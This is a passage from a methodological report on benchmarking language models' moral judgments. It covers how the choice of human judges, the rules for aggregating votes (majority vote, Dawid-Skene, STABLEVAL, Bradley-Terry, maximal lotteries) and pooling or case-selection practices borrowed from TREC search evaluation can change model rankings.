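The paper does not rank the models separately for each group, but its figures allow a partial answer. Opus 4.6's average varied between countries almost twice as much as Mistral Large's. The gap between the two models must therefore have a standard deviation across countries of at least 0.015, the difference between their own standard deviations. Their overall scores are only 0.005 apart, so their order almost certainly reverses in some countries. The top four models are unlikely to change places with the other six, because the gap between the two groups is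 0.088. A buyer could be fairly confident about which models are in the top four on this survey, whichever country's answers formed the key, but not about the order of second, third and fourth. Those three are hard to separate even with everyone's answers combined, because the models' own answers vary.

A model may also score well by giving cautious answers. If it always picks the middle of the scale, it is never more than half the scale away from anyone's answer. Wightman and colleagues report that Mistral Large and one of the Claude Opus models often chose middle answers (they give the Opus version as 4.7 in one place and 4.6 in another). People who tend to give extreme answers will be further from such models, whatever their values. The researchers concluded that this habit explained only part of the gaps between groups.

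They also tested whether the differences between countries came only from demographics. They reweighted each country's respondents to match the whole sample on characteristics such as age, education, income and religion, and the differences hardly shrank. Benchmark designers therefore can't assume that a varied set of judges from one country will represent people elsewhere.

### Rules of thumb about right and wrong

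*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 models with 100 Americans on 400 rules of thumb, such as "You should always help out your family with money". For each rule, 50 people estimated what share of the population would agree with it, choosing one of five options from "under 1%" to "over 90%". The models answered the same question. A model's distance from a group is the average number of steps between its answer and the group's most common answer across the rules.

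Nine of the 11 models were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and all 11 were closest to people who had never married and people without children. Since nearly all the models share these leanings, the leanings should affect the ranking less than the scores. Gender could matter more, because six models were closest to women and five to men. But the groups are small. For example, only 11 annotators were over 50, so about five or six of them saw each rule. The most common answer among so few people depends a lot on chance, which tends to make the group look further from every model.

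Changing the prompt altered the ranking in this study far more than any change of judge described so far. Galarnyk and colleagues asked the question in several ways, including once with the bare options and once with a short description of each, such as "This is a common belief, shared by many." In the average over all 400 rules, adding the descriptions moved Gemini 1.0 Pro from tenth place to first and Llama 3.1 8B from second to last. Tau between the two rankings is −0.29, so more pairs of models changed order than kept it. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be steadier, but comparing rankings across groups of people still requires keeping the prompt fixed.

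### Dilemmas on which people are divided

Russo and colleagues compared ten models' verdicts with people's on the Moral Dilemma Dataset, a set of 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit. The gap between people's and a model's share of "acceptable" verdicts averaged 0.23 to 0.25 for the three OpenAI models and 0.29 to 0.34 for the other seven. They also sorted the dilemmas into five sets by how much people agreed. The models matched people well where at least 90% gave the same verdict, but the gap for the OpenAI models rose to about 0.34 on the most evenly divided dilemmas.

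Chance explains some of that increase. With about 32 human votes and 32 model answers per dilemma, even a model that matched the population perfectly would show an average gap of about 0.10 on an evenly split dilemma and 0.04 on one where 95% agree. The rest is mostly due to models giving the same answer nearly every time. A model that always gives the answer chosen by 55% of people has a gap of 0.45.

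The dilemmas on which models can differ most are therefore also the ones where the choice of judges most affects rankings. Suppose model A finds an action acceptable 60% of the time and model B 40%. If 54% of one group and 46% of another accept the action, A is closer to the first group and B to the second. On another dilemma, 95% and 87% of the two groups accept the action, while A accepts it 90% of the time and B 70%. The groups are still 8 points apart, but A is closer to both. If one group were consistently more permissive, reversals like the one in the first example would add up over many divided dilemmas, and an answer key based on that group's judgments would favour the more permissive model.

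The ranking also depended on how much the models' answers were allowed to vary. At the setting that makes answers as uniform as possible, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest gap of the ten models, 0.41. At a setting that allows more variety, its gap was 0.29 and it tied for fourth.

### Data that could settle the question

Russo and colleagues already have much of the data needed to test this directly. They estimated the age, gender and political leaning of the people who judged the dilemmas from the other Reddit forums where those people commented, and used the estimates to write personas for the models to adopt. The same estimates could be used to split the human votes into, say, a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer key, and to rank the ten models under each. With only about 16 votes per dilemma in each key, the two rankings would differ somewhat by chance. Splitting the voters at random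 and ranking the models again would show how large that chance difference is.

Other projects have come close to testing this. *STREAM* (2023) scored models on 120 moral scenarios using 1,062 judgments from university graduates in China aged 18 to 44. The models could have been re-ranked if a second group had judged the same scenarios. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) collected moral judgments from two separate groups, but this was a preliminary study with ten people in each group.

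*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is probably the largest source of suitable conversations. It holds 8,011 conversations between people and language models, with the people's scores for the replies. The organisers encouraged many participants to discuss their values or a controversial subject. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) analysed 7,960 of the conversations, held by 1,394 people from 74 countries with 21 models, and counted 4,867 of these two kinds. Researchers could use only those 4,867 to rank the models separately for each group of participants. However, as Jha points out, no two people in PRISM rated the same conversation. If conservatives and progressives ranked the models differently, they might simply have asked about different things.

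## How should conflicting judgments be combined into a score or a ranking?

A dataset that records every person's verdict still needs a rule for turning the verdicts into scores, and the choice of rule can change which model ranks first. Some rules treat disagreement as error around a true answer, which suits factual questions. Others treat the judges as voters who hold different views. For disputed moral cases, it is usually safer to publish separate scores for different groups of judges, even if somebody later combines them.

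### One set of votes under three rules

Suppose five judges say whether an action is acceptable in each of three cases. Two AI models answer each case ten times because their answers vary.

| Action | Judges 1, 2 and 3 | Judges 4 and 5 | Judges who accept it | Model A's answers accepting it | Model B's answers accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to pay for a brother's degree | Acceptable | Unacceptable | 60% | 100% | 40% |
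| Keeping a wallet found in the street | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Reporting a friend for a small tax fraud | Unacceptable | Acceptable | 40% | 0% | 40% |

A majority rule compares each model's most frequent answer with the verdict of most judges. Model A is right on all three cases. Model B usually calls the refusal to pay unacceptable, so it is right on two.

A distributional rule compares the model's answers with the full spread of votes. A common measure is total variation:

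distance = ½ × sum over verdicts of |share of judges − share of the model's answers|

In the case of the brother's degree, model A's distance is ½ × (|0.6 − 1| + |0.4 − 0|) = 0.4. With only two possible verdicts, this equals the gap between the two shares of "acceptable", which is the measure Russo and colleagues used. Model A's average distance over the three cases is 0.27 and model B's is 0.10, so B ranks higher.

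The third rule scores the models separately against each group's verdicts.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all five judges | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | A |
| Average total variation (lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.10 | B |
| Verdicts of judges 1, 2 and 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | A |
| Verdicts of judges 4 and 5 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | B |

Anyone who wants a single winner from the group scores still has to weight the groups. If both groups count equally, the models tie. If every judge counts equally, A wins 0.73 to 0.67. If each model is judged by its lowest group score, B wins. A benchmark's builders should choose a weighting before they see which model it favours.

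Model B does well on the distributional rule partly because it is inconsistent. When asked about the brother's degree, it gives one answer four times in ten and the opposite answer otherwise. This imitates public opinion fairly well but is odd behaviour for an adviser. The rule is better for testing whether a model's answers reflect how divided people are than for testing whether its advice is good.

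Keeping every vote doesn't necessarily help the minority either. If each answer earns the share of judges who agree with it, model A scores 0.73 and model B 0.63, and any model can maximize its score by always giving the majority's answer.

The groups can also be formed without a questionnaire. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a method that clusters judges by how often they give the same labels. Here it should separate judges 1 to 3 from judges 4 and 5, since each group is unanimous and the two groups agree only about the wallet. Because the method puts judges who agree in the same cluster, the clusters will disagree with each other, and their split is informative only if it also appears on cases not used in the clustering.

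The way researchers ask for votes can also make a case look more disputed than it is. Suppose half the judges think only "acceptable" is a reasonable answer, and the other half think both answers are reasonable. If the second half pick "unacceptable" when forced to choose, the votes split evenly, even though every judge thinks "acceptable" is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, using five commercial models that rated how toxic texts were. When they used the usual methods of checking the models against forced human choices, they selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one they selected when they allowed for several reasonable answers.

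### The case for majority vote

Majority vote works well when there is a true answer and judges make independent mistakes. If each of five judges is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) worked out the conditions under which no other method of combining labels can recover the true labels with less error. They argue that when these conditions hold, expert labels and other costly remedies add little. This is a good reason to use majority vote when checking whether a summary matches its source.

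When judges disagree about values, the minority's votes are not mistakes, so majority vote can't be justified as a way to remove errors. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites earlier work on hate speech which argues that the majority may be systematically wrong when few judges belong to the group a statement targets. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) criticises majority vote more broadly, as a discriminatory practice that typically favours a Western, white and male perspective. It adds that measures such as kappa encourage researchers to drop judges who differ. A more balanced group of judges would weaken that particular bias, since the winning perspective depends on who does the judging. But even if the judges matched the population exactly, a community that makes up 10% of it would lose every vote on which it stood alone.

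### Estimating which judges to trust

A more elaborate approach gives some judges more weight than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for patient records, where observers make errors and the true answers are unknown. Their method estimates the true answers and the error rates together.

It can start by treating the majority's verdicts as true and counting how often each judge departs from them. It then uses those error rates to recalculate how probable each possible truth is:

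P(true verdict is *c*) ∝ (share of cases whose true verdict is *c*) × product over judges of P(this judge's vote if *c* is true)

The method then re-estimates the error rates from the new probabilities and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change. A strict judge who often rejects good answers does little harm, because the method gives that judge's rejections less weight.

The first round on the five judges above shows what can go wrong. To keep the arithmetic short, this example gives each judge a single accuracy rate, treats both verdicts as equally likely beforehand, and adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each judge's record. Judges 1 to 3 matched the majority on all three cases, so their accuracy is 4/5, or 0.8. Judges 4 and 5 each matched it once, so theirs is 2/5, or 0.4. In the case of the brother's degree, the votes have a probability of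 0.8³ × 0.6² = 0.184 if the refusal is acceptable, and 0.2³ × 0.4² = 0.0013 if it is not. The method now gives a 99% probability that the refusal is acceptable.

The method now makes the majority answer in a three-to-two vote nearly certain. It gives the answer about the wallet a slightly lower probability, 97%, even though all five judges agreed, because it now counts support from judges 4 and 5 as weak evidence against an answer. Three cases are far too few to use the method seriously, but even with thousands, it cannot distinguish a minority with consistent values of its own from judges who keep making the same mistakes.

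Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, applied a version of this method to moral labels. Nearly 700 people had labeled more than 100,000 texts with the moral values each text expressed, such as care, fairness or loyalty. Measured against the estimated truth, the average human missed 52.7% of the values that were present, while three AI models missed 19.4%. The models also reported absent values somewhat more often, in 16.1% of cases against 10.1% for humans. Skorski and Landowska conclude that people systematically overlook moral content. They had an independent expert examine some of the texts in which the models found much more than people did, and the expert mostly agreed with the models.

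The figures could also mean that many of the human judges set a higher bar for marking a value. One post asked whether the French president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". No human marked any moral value in it, but Claude Sonnet 4 marked care, fairness and authority. Whether a call to remove a dictator expresses care for his people depends on where one draws the line, and a statistical method cannot settle that by assuming a true answer exists.

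### Partial credit and stable rankings

In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) adapt Dawid and Skene's method to ranking AI systems. Judges label each system's response as incorrect, partly correct or correct. The usual approach would keep only the most probable label, but STABLEVAL keeps all the probabilities and turns them into partial credit:

credit = sum over levels of P(level) × value of that level

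Suppose a response has a 10% chance of being incorrect, a 30% chance of being partly correct and a 60% chance of being correct, and the three levels are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. The response gets 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.75, instead of the full point it would get from the most probable label alone. A system's score is the average credit of its responses.

The aim is a ranking that does not depend on which judges happened to take part. To measure this, Bonagiri and colleagues rank the systems with all the judges, rank them again with a random subset of a fixed size, and calculate the tau between the two rankings:

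stability = average over random subsets of tau(ranking from all judges, ranking from the subset)

(They use tau-b, a version of tau that allows for ties.) A value of 1 means that no subset changes the order.

They also offer a proof that majority vote must fall below 1 whenever a single vote decides at least one label, but the proposition as worded is too strong. One of their own datasets, QAGS, has about three yes-or-no judgments per item. About a third of its items were not unanimous, yet the majority-vote ranking never changed in their tests. A changed label affects the order only if the systems' scores are close, a condition that appears in their proof sketch but not in the proposition.

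For the real datasets, the results tables give the standard deviation of a system's rank across subsets of judges, in places, not tau.

| Dataset | Systems | Judges | Unanimous items | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (answers from chatbots) | 6 | 65 | 16.6% | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 2 | 69.2% | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
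| ConvAbuse (abuse in conversations) | 2 | 8 | 78.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS (factual accuracy of summaries) | 2 | 169 | 65.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On MT-Bench, where judges disagreed most, STABLEVAL reduced the typical movement in rank by about a quarter. The practical gain was small, because the typical movement was already less than one place and all three methods put the six chatbots in the same order. On the 39 medical summaries, STABLEVAL was less stable than majority vote, probably because two judges provide too little data to estimate error rates.

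The perfect results on the other two datasets are weak evidence because each dataset compares only two systems, and their scores were far apart (0.19 and 0.04 on ConvAbuse, 0.72 and 0.53 on QAGS). The simulations also don't show much benefit from partial credit in particular. When the researchers varied the number of labels per item, STABLEVAL and ordinary Dawid-Skene had identical stability, between 0.989 and 0.992, and majority vote was only slightly less stable.

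A more basic limit is that this definition of stability tests for random disagreement but not for a leaning that most of the judges share, because a random subset of judges tends to resemble the full set. A rule that ignored the votes and listed the systems alphabetically would also get a perfect stability score of 1.

Partial credit does not solve the problem of minority judges either. In the worked example, the votes on the brother's degree split 60 to 40, but after one round of reweighting, the minority's answer would earn less than 0.01 of a point. Like Dawid and Skene's method, STABLEVAL assumes that each response has one true quality level and that judges err independently, but people who share a moral view do not. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that such methods, if misapplied, "could obscure genuine minority perspectives", and that a more stable ranking is not necessarily fair.

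The objection is serious enough to rule out weighting judges by their agreement with the majority as the default for disputed moral cases. Discounting careless judges is still useful, but there are better ways to identify them. Researchers could show each judge a few cases twice and give less weight to those who contradict themselves, although some of those people may have changed their minds. They could also estimate error rates separately within groups of judges who broadly share the same values.

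### Rankings that represent minorities

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) recommends treating judges as voters, not purely as noisy sensors of an objective truth. This approach draws on social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences. Most of the recent work concerns comparisons between two models' answers.

LMArena, a public website that collects such comparisons, ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each model *i* one strength score *s*:

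P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s_i* − *s_j*))

Bradley-Terry gives each model one score for all users, which can hide how poorly the top models suit a minority. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. Every comparison splits 60 to 40, so Bradley-Terry ranks the models from a to f, and the top three are the ones the minority likes least. In a second population, the comparisons split the same way, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Bradley-Terry ranks the models identically for both populations because it uses only the totals for each pair.

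Haghtalab and colleagues therefore propose that a ranking should meet a condition called local stability. The top *k* places fail this condition if more than 1/*k* of users prefer the same outside model to every model in those places. In the first population, the top three are a, b and c, but 40% of users prefer f to all of them. This exceeds the 33% limit for a top three, so the ranking fails. A top three of a, b and f passes.

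Their algorithm fills the top *k* places in rounds. The first round uses about half the places for a set of models that leaves at most about a quarter of users unsatisfied. The second uses about half of the remaining places for those unsatisfied users, and so on. To get a full ranking, the algorithm makes lists of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models and joins them, leaving out repeats. A simpler version that adds one model at a time has no strong guarantee but did slightly better in tests.

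The main algorithm's guarantee is weak for short lists. For a single list of *k* models, the proof shows that no model outside the list has the support of more than about 16/*k* of users, which rules out nothing until *k* is above 16. For a full ranking, the bound is about 64/*k*. The case for using the algorithm on a leaderboard of 20 models therefore depends on experiments.

Haghtalab and colleagues could not run their method on LMArena's existing votes because it has to choose which models each user compares, so they simulated users. For each of the 20 largest categories of prompts, they calculated a ranking of 20 models from the real votes and created users whose preferences varied around that ranking. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, Bradley-Terry failed the condition for the top four and the top five. When they varied more, it failed only for the top five, and when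 they varied a great deal, it met the condition in every test. Both new algorithms met the condition in every test at all three levels of variation.

Haghtalab and colleagues' example rankings suggest where the failure came from. An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro was the favourite in the two largest categories, which had about 30% of the votes, but Bradley-Terry placed it sixth. The threshold is 25% for a place in the top four and 20% for the top five. The simpler algorithm moved the preview up to second and moved Grok 3, which was not the favourite in any category, from third to eighth.

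Bradley-Terry probably did not treat these users badly. In one of the two categories, the second choice was the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first on the leaderboard, and in the other it was a version of ChatGPT that ranked second. The condition counts how many people prefer an outside model but not how much they prefer it, so people who lack only a slightly better version of the top model count the same as people who have no acceptable model. The groups were also defined by the subject of the prompt, not by the users' values.

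### Lotteries instead of rankings

Maximal lotteries give up the ranking altogether. The result is a set of probabilities, such as 70% for one model and 30% for another. For each pair of models, the method first calculates a margin:

margin of *i* over *j* = (wins of *i* − wins of *j*) / number of comparisons between them

A maximal lottery assigns models the probabilities that do best against the strongest opponent. A model drawn from this lottery has at least an even chance of beating any other model, judged by the pooled votes. A computer can find the lottery with linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints.

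*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to accept an answer in this form. If a model beats every other model head to head, it should win overall. If it wins with two separate sets of voters, it should also win when they vote together. No rule that doesn't use chance can always meet both requirements, but maximal lotteries do. Adding exact copies of a model to a maximal lottery also only splits the original's probability among them, whereas a company can distort a leaderboard based on Elo, a rating system similar to Bradley-Terry, by releasing ten near-identical versions of a model.

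A maximal lottery does not protect minorities, however. In the 60-to-40 population, model a beats every other model, so it gets the whole lottery, although 40% of users like it least. The result can also change abruptly with a small shift in the mix of users. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example with three models and two groups of users in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*. Among English speakers, model 1 beats both others 80 to 20, and model 2 beats model 3 by the same margin. Among Spanish speakers, model 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each by 80 to 20. If English speakers make up 51% of the users, model 1 gets the whole lottery. At 49%, by the same formula, models 1 and 3 get about half each.

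Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which maximise the worst result over a range of possible populations. A setting from 0 to 1 limits how much of the population can shift between groups. At 0, the result is an ordinary maximal lottery, and at 1, the lottery maximises the result for its least satisfied group. In the 60-to-40 population, a setting of 1 would split the probability equally between a and f. The worst win rate with either group would then be 25%, compared with 0% for model a alone.

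They tested the method on 37,109 LMArena votes on 23 models, grouped by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust one spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes that the method had not used, robust lotteries raised the win rate with the least satisfied group and lowered it modestly with the most satisfied ones. They had a similar effect on HUMAINE's votes, grouped by ethnicity or politics. (The paper does not report results by age, the characteristic that had moved HUMAINE's rankings most.)

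The evidence that language groups prefer different models is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Khalaf and colleagues report "reversal" rates of 42% to 47% for the five most disputed pairs of models. The rate is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen votes come from languages that favour opposite models, so it depends on how many votes each side has, not how strongly they disagree. With two sides, it cannot exceed 50%. The most disputed pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4, had 54 comparisons in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese. A majority among five votes can easily arise by chance, and these five pairs were the most extreme of 253.

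A lottery is practical for a company that can offer its users several models. It is less useful to a hospital that has to choose one, since drawing the model at random would be hard to justify to patients. The lottery also doesn't rank the models it gives zero probability, so if the hospital cannot afford any of the winners, it has to rerun the calculation with a limit on cost, which the method allows. Lanctot and colleagues get closer to a ranking by removing the winners, running the lottery again on the remaining models, and repeating this until none are left. This sorts the models into tiers but doesn't order them within a tier. Tau can't be used to check whether a single lottery's result holds with different judges, so one would have to compare the sets of winners or their win rates with each group of judges.

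## Does the way cases and answers are collected favour some models?

The way cases and answers are collected can favour some models. A search engine loses points when it returns good documents that nobody has judged, and an AI model can lose points in a similar way when other models supplied a benchmark's cases or scoring guide. Search researchers have measured this effect on their own collections and found it tiny on the best ones, but a collection from 2021 was unfit for reuse. Builders of moral benchmarks could run a similar test if they recorded which model contributed what.

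### How a new system loses points

TREC scores every document outside the pool as not relevant. Suppose a topic asks about treatments for heart attacks. Systems A and B match words, and a judge reads the first four results from each, which form the pool. System C, tested a year later, also finds documents that use only the medical term, "myocardial infarction". TREC scores those documents as not relevant because they are outside the pool, even if they answer the question.

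| Rank | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Document 1, relevant | Document 2, relevant | Document 7, relevant but unjudged |
| 2 | Document 2, relevant | Document 1, relevant | Document 8, relevant but unjudged |
| 3 | Document 3, not relevant | Document 5, not relevant | Document 1, relevant |
| 4 | Document 4, relevant | Document 6, not relevant | Document 9, relevant but unjudged |
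| Official precision | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Precision with all nine documents judged | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

C is the best of the three systems but comes last, because three of its four good documents count as failures.

This error can only lower a newcomer's score. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, therefore think that published claims of improvement on old collections remain valid. But a good new method may look no better than the old ones, and its inventors may drop it.

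One remedy is to skip the unjudged documents. Chris Buckley and Ellen Voorhees proposed a measure called bpref in 2004, which checks how often a system ranks known relevant documents above known irrelevant ones:

bpref = (1/*R*) × sum over the relevant documents returned of (1 − *n*/min(*R*, *N*))

Here *R* is the number of documents the judge marked relevant and *N* the number marked not relevant. For each relevant document, *n* is the number of documents marked not relevant that rank above it, capped at *R*. In the example, *R* and *N* are both 3. A scores (1 + 1 + 2/3)/3, or 0.89, B scores 0.67, and C scores 0.33 because it returned only one of the three known relevant documents.

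If C's list continues with documents 2 and 4 at ranks 5 and 6, its bpref rises to a perfect 1, while its average precision under the official key is only 0.41. So bpref removes the penalty for unjudged documents but gives no credit for them. It also works only if the judged documents are a fair sample of the rest.

### Leaving out one system's finds

In 1998 Justin Zobel tested how much this bias mattered at TREC. He could not test future systems, so he treated each existing one as if it had been built after the answer key. For each run, his method, now called the leave-out-uniques test, removes from the answer key the relevant documents that only that run contributed, then scores the run again. In the example, document 4 is the only relevant document that A alone contributed. Without it, A's precision falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

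Real runs lost much less. Soboroff reports in *Overview of TREC 2021* that scores changed by an average of 0.5% for the TREC-5 collection and 2.2% for TREC-3, and that no TREC-5 run changed by more than 3.5%. Zobel also found that the pools had missed many relevant documents, but these had little effect on comparisons because they were spread evenly across the runs and were mostly on topics that already had many relevant documents.

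Runs from the same research group tend to find the same documents, so researchers later made the test stricter by removing every relevant document that only one group had contributed, even if several of its runs had found it. Buckley and colleagues report that scores changed by an average of 0.8% for TREC-8 and 1.1% for a web collection from the following year. Changing the judges can alter scores by as much, so researchers considered these collections reusable. Scores changed more for two cross-language collections, by averages of 6.3% and 8.0%.

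### A pool full of title words

In 2005, the test indicated a possible problem with AQUAINT, a collection of about a million news stories. NIST had expected a good pool because it drew on 50 varied runs, some produced with human help. Buckley's company, Sabir Research, submitted one of the runs. The company built its queries from the 250 most frequent terms in documents that judges had already marked relevant to the same topics in an older collection.

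The Sabir run scored 0.266, slightly above the median. But about 405 of the 2,750 documents it put into the pool were relevant and came from no other run. Without them, it would have scored 0.202, nearly a quarter less.

The other runs had concentrated on documents containing the words of the topic's title. Buckley and colleagues measured this by calculating the share of relevant documents that contained each title word, then averaging the shares. For the same 50 topics, the average was 0.72 in AQUAINT and 0.59 in the older collection, and it was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of the topics. AQUAINT had about three times as many news stories, and judges read only the top 55 results from each run. Documents with the title words filled most of those places and kept out relevant documents that were worded differently.

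The problem is probably worse in the collections that TREC built in 2004 and 2005 from 25 million web pages. On average, a title word appeared in nearly 90% of their known relevant documents. Yet the average change in the leave-out-uniques test was only 3.9% for the 2005 collection, and bpref ranked the runs almost exactly as average precision did. Buckley and colleagues think these checks were falsely reassuring. The test can reveal a bias only if at least one contributor doesn't share it, and most of the runs had searched with the title words, so removing the documents that only one group had found changed little.

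They admit that their evidence about the web collections is circumstantial. A smaller web collection from 1999 also had a high title-word figure, 0.85, but when they searched it for missing relevant documents, they found less than one per topic. Other evidence comes from the track's 2006 edition, in which Soboroff (2007) had judges read a random sample of further documents as well as a shallow pool. The systems ranked somewhat differently on the sample than on the pool.

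### Old judgments and new systems

Voorhees and colleagues tested TREC-8, a NIST collection from 1999, with five new systems, three of which used neural methods that did not exist when it was built. They pooled the top 50 results of these systems and of 52 old runs that had not contributed to the original pools. Judges then read the 3,842 documents that nobody had yet judged and marked only 158 relevant. No system had found more than 23 of these, or about one for every two topics.

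Adding the new judgments hardly changed the ranking of the 134 runs. Tau between the old and new rankings was 0.993 by mean average precision and 0.999 by precision in the first ten results. This is strong evidence for the collection, though the neural systems, trained on other data, finished only 51st, 84th and 96th. A better neural system might find more relevant documents that were never judged. Voorhees and colleagues consider a serious error unlikely, because it would require the system to find many such documents and rank them above most of the known relevant ones.

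TREC-8 owes much of its quality to runs in which people helped with the search. These runs alone contributed 1,131 of the 4,728 relevant documents in the original answer key. When Voorhees and colleagues tried to rebuild the pools without them, new systems and the remaining old runs recovered fewer than 100 of the 1,131.

Shallow pools are less reliable. In 2020, TREC built a collection of COVID-19 research articles over several rounds. In *Building Reusable Test Collections*, Voorhees ranked the first round's runs using that round's judgments, then ranked them again after the second round added more judgments. The two rankings were still close, with a tau of about 0.95, but one run moved 33 places when the measure was precision in the first five results.

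The 2021 Deep Learning collection had a different problem, which was that the number of relevant documents grew but the judging budget did not. Its organisers had enlarged the set of passages from 8.8 million to 138 million and the set of full documents from 3.2 million to 11.9 million. Voorhees reports that on 40 of the 57 document topics, more than half of the documents the judges read were relevant, so there were probably many more relevant documents they never read.

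Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022) conclude in *Too many Relevants* that the TREC 2021 deep learning collection is not reusable. Even the systems that had contributed to it were hard to compare. Recall-based measures were unreliable because nobody knew how many relevant documents there were, and measures based on the first few results could not separate the systems because many topics were so easy that perfect scores were common. *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers warned participants about reusing the data. NIST still distributes the data, and its data page, *2021 Deep Learning Track* (2022), offers an expanded answer key and warns against comparing scores from it with scores from the original key.

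In 2022 the organisers switched to new queries that had played no part in building the collection. Judges dropped a query if at least half of the first 100 passages they read were relevant, or if none were. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track*, report that 76 of 250 candidate queries were kept. The best neural system beat the best traditional one by 125% on passages, compared with 36% the year before. Craswell and colleagues suspect that the harder queries were partly responsible. If so, the choice of cases can change how large the gap between the same two kinds of system appears.

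### Moral cases from a single source

A moral benchmark with fixed verdicts has no pool, but its choice of cases can also favour some models. Several benchmarks take their dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, where most posts are about quarrels with relatives, partners and friends. A ranking based on these dilemmas may not hold for those at work or in a hospital. The forum may also be in the models' training data, which would help a model that has learned how its users vote.

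Something similar happened in the 2021 search track. Besides NIST's judgments, it had an older answer key that could credit only documents whose web addresses were in the earlier collection. These were 2.7 million of the 12 million documents, so they would make up about 22% of a random selection. They made up about 72% of some systems' top ten results. Some increase was expected because the earlier collection was built around similar queries, but Craswell and colleagues think these systems had also learned to rank old addresses higher, because every correct document in their training data was old.

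These systems did particularly well with the older key but were not the best according to NIST's judges. Tau between the two rankings was only 0.43, but it rose to 0.56 when Craswell and colleagues removed all the newer documents, and the systems that had favoured old addresses no longer stood out. A model trained on a forum's verdicts could gain a similar advantage on a benchmark from that forum. Comparing its rank there with its rank on dilemmas from elsewhere would help show whether it had.

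### Cases that models write or filter

Some builders have a model write part of the benchmark. For *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) started with the prompts in DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety. A Mistral model sorted the prompts into 14 subjects, and Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote more for subjects that had too few. Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMA 2 then rated how safe each prompt was.

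Naseem and colleagues used different models to build the benchmark and to rate it, to prevent bias. But Llama 3.1 and LLaMA 2 come from the same company and may behave similarly, so using different versions may not be enough. The results give no sign that LLaMA 2 benefited, since GPT-4o was the most consistent rater.

It is also hard to tell how much Llama 3.1 wrote. It must have written all 15 prompts about animal abuse, because the sorted DICES prompts included none. Under the paper's method, Llama should write new prompts only for subjects with fewer than 100, but the counts rise in every subject. The final total of 43,050 prompts is exactly 350 × 123, the number of conversations in the smaller DICES set times the number of people recruited to rate them, so it is doubtful that the prompts are all different.

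Another common practice is to keep only cases that an older model gets wrong, so that the benchmark stays difficult. This puts models that resemble the older one at a disadvantage. Suppose the older model gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, and the builders keep the 200 it fails. Two newer models each get 800 of the original 1,000 right. One makes mistakes unrelated to the older model's, so it gets about 160 of the 200 right, or 80%. The other is the older model's successor and repeats half of its mistakes, so it gets 100 right, or 50%.

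Filtering of this kind also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 labels are mistakes, and the older model gives the answer that careful judges would give 80% of the time. It will be marked wrong on about 24 of the 30 mislabelled cases, which it answered correctly, and on about 194 of the other 970, which it answered wrongly. Of the 218 cases that remain, 11% have a wrong label, up from 3%. Filtering a moral benchmark is likely to raise the share of disputed labels in the same way, since a model that sides with the minority is also marked wrong.

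Difficult cases can still be worth using. The 50 AQUAINT topics were also ones on which earlier systems had done poorly. But selecting cases that several unrelated models do poorly on is safer than relying on a single model's failures.

### Scoring guides taken from models' answers

The closest match to an unjudged document is a good answer that the scoring guide leaves out. Suppose the dilemma is whether someone should take a job abroad when their father is frail. The benchmark's builders read the answers of models A and B and list ten good points, such as hiring a carer or asking a sister to help. A covers seven of the ten. A new model, C, covers only four, but it makes five other points that careful judges would accept, such as asking the father what he wants.

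| Scoring guide | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Ten points from A and B | 7 of 10 (70%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| The same points plus C's five | 7 of 15 (47%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |

The risk is similar when a benchmark matches free-text answers to a few prepared actions, as D2VBench does with its four actions per dilemma. A model that proposes a sensible fifth action may get little credit for it.

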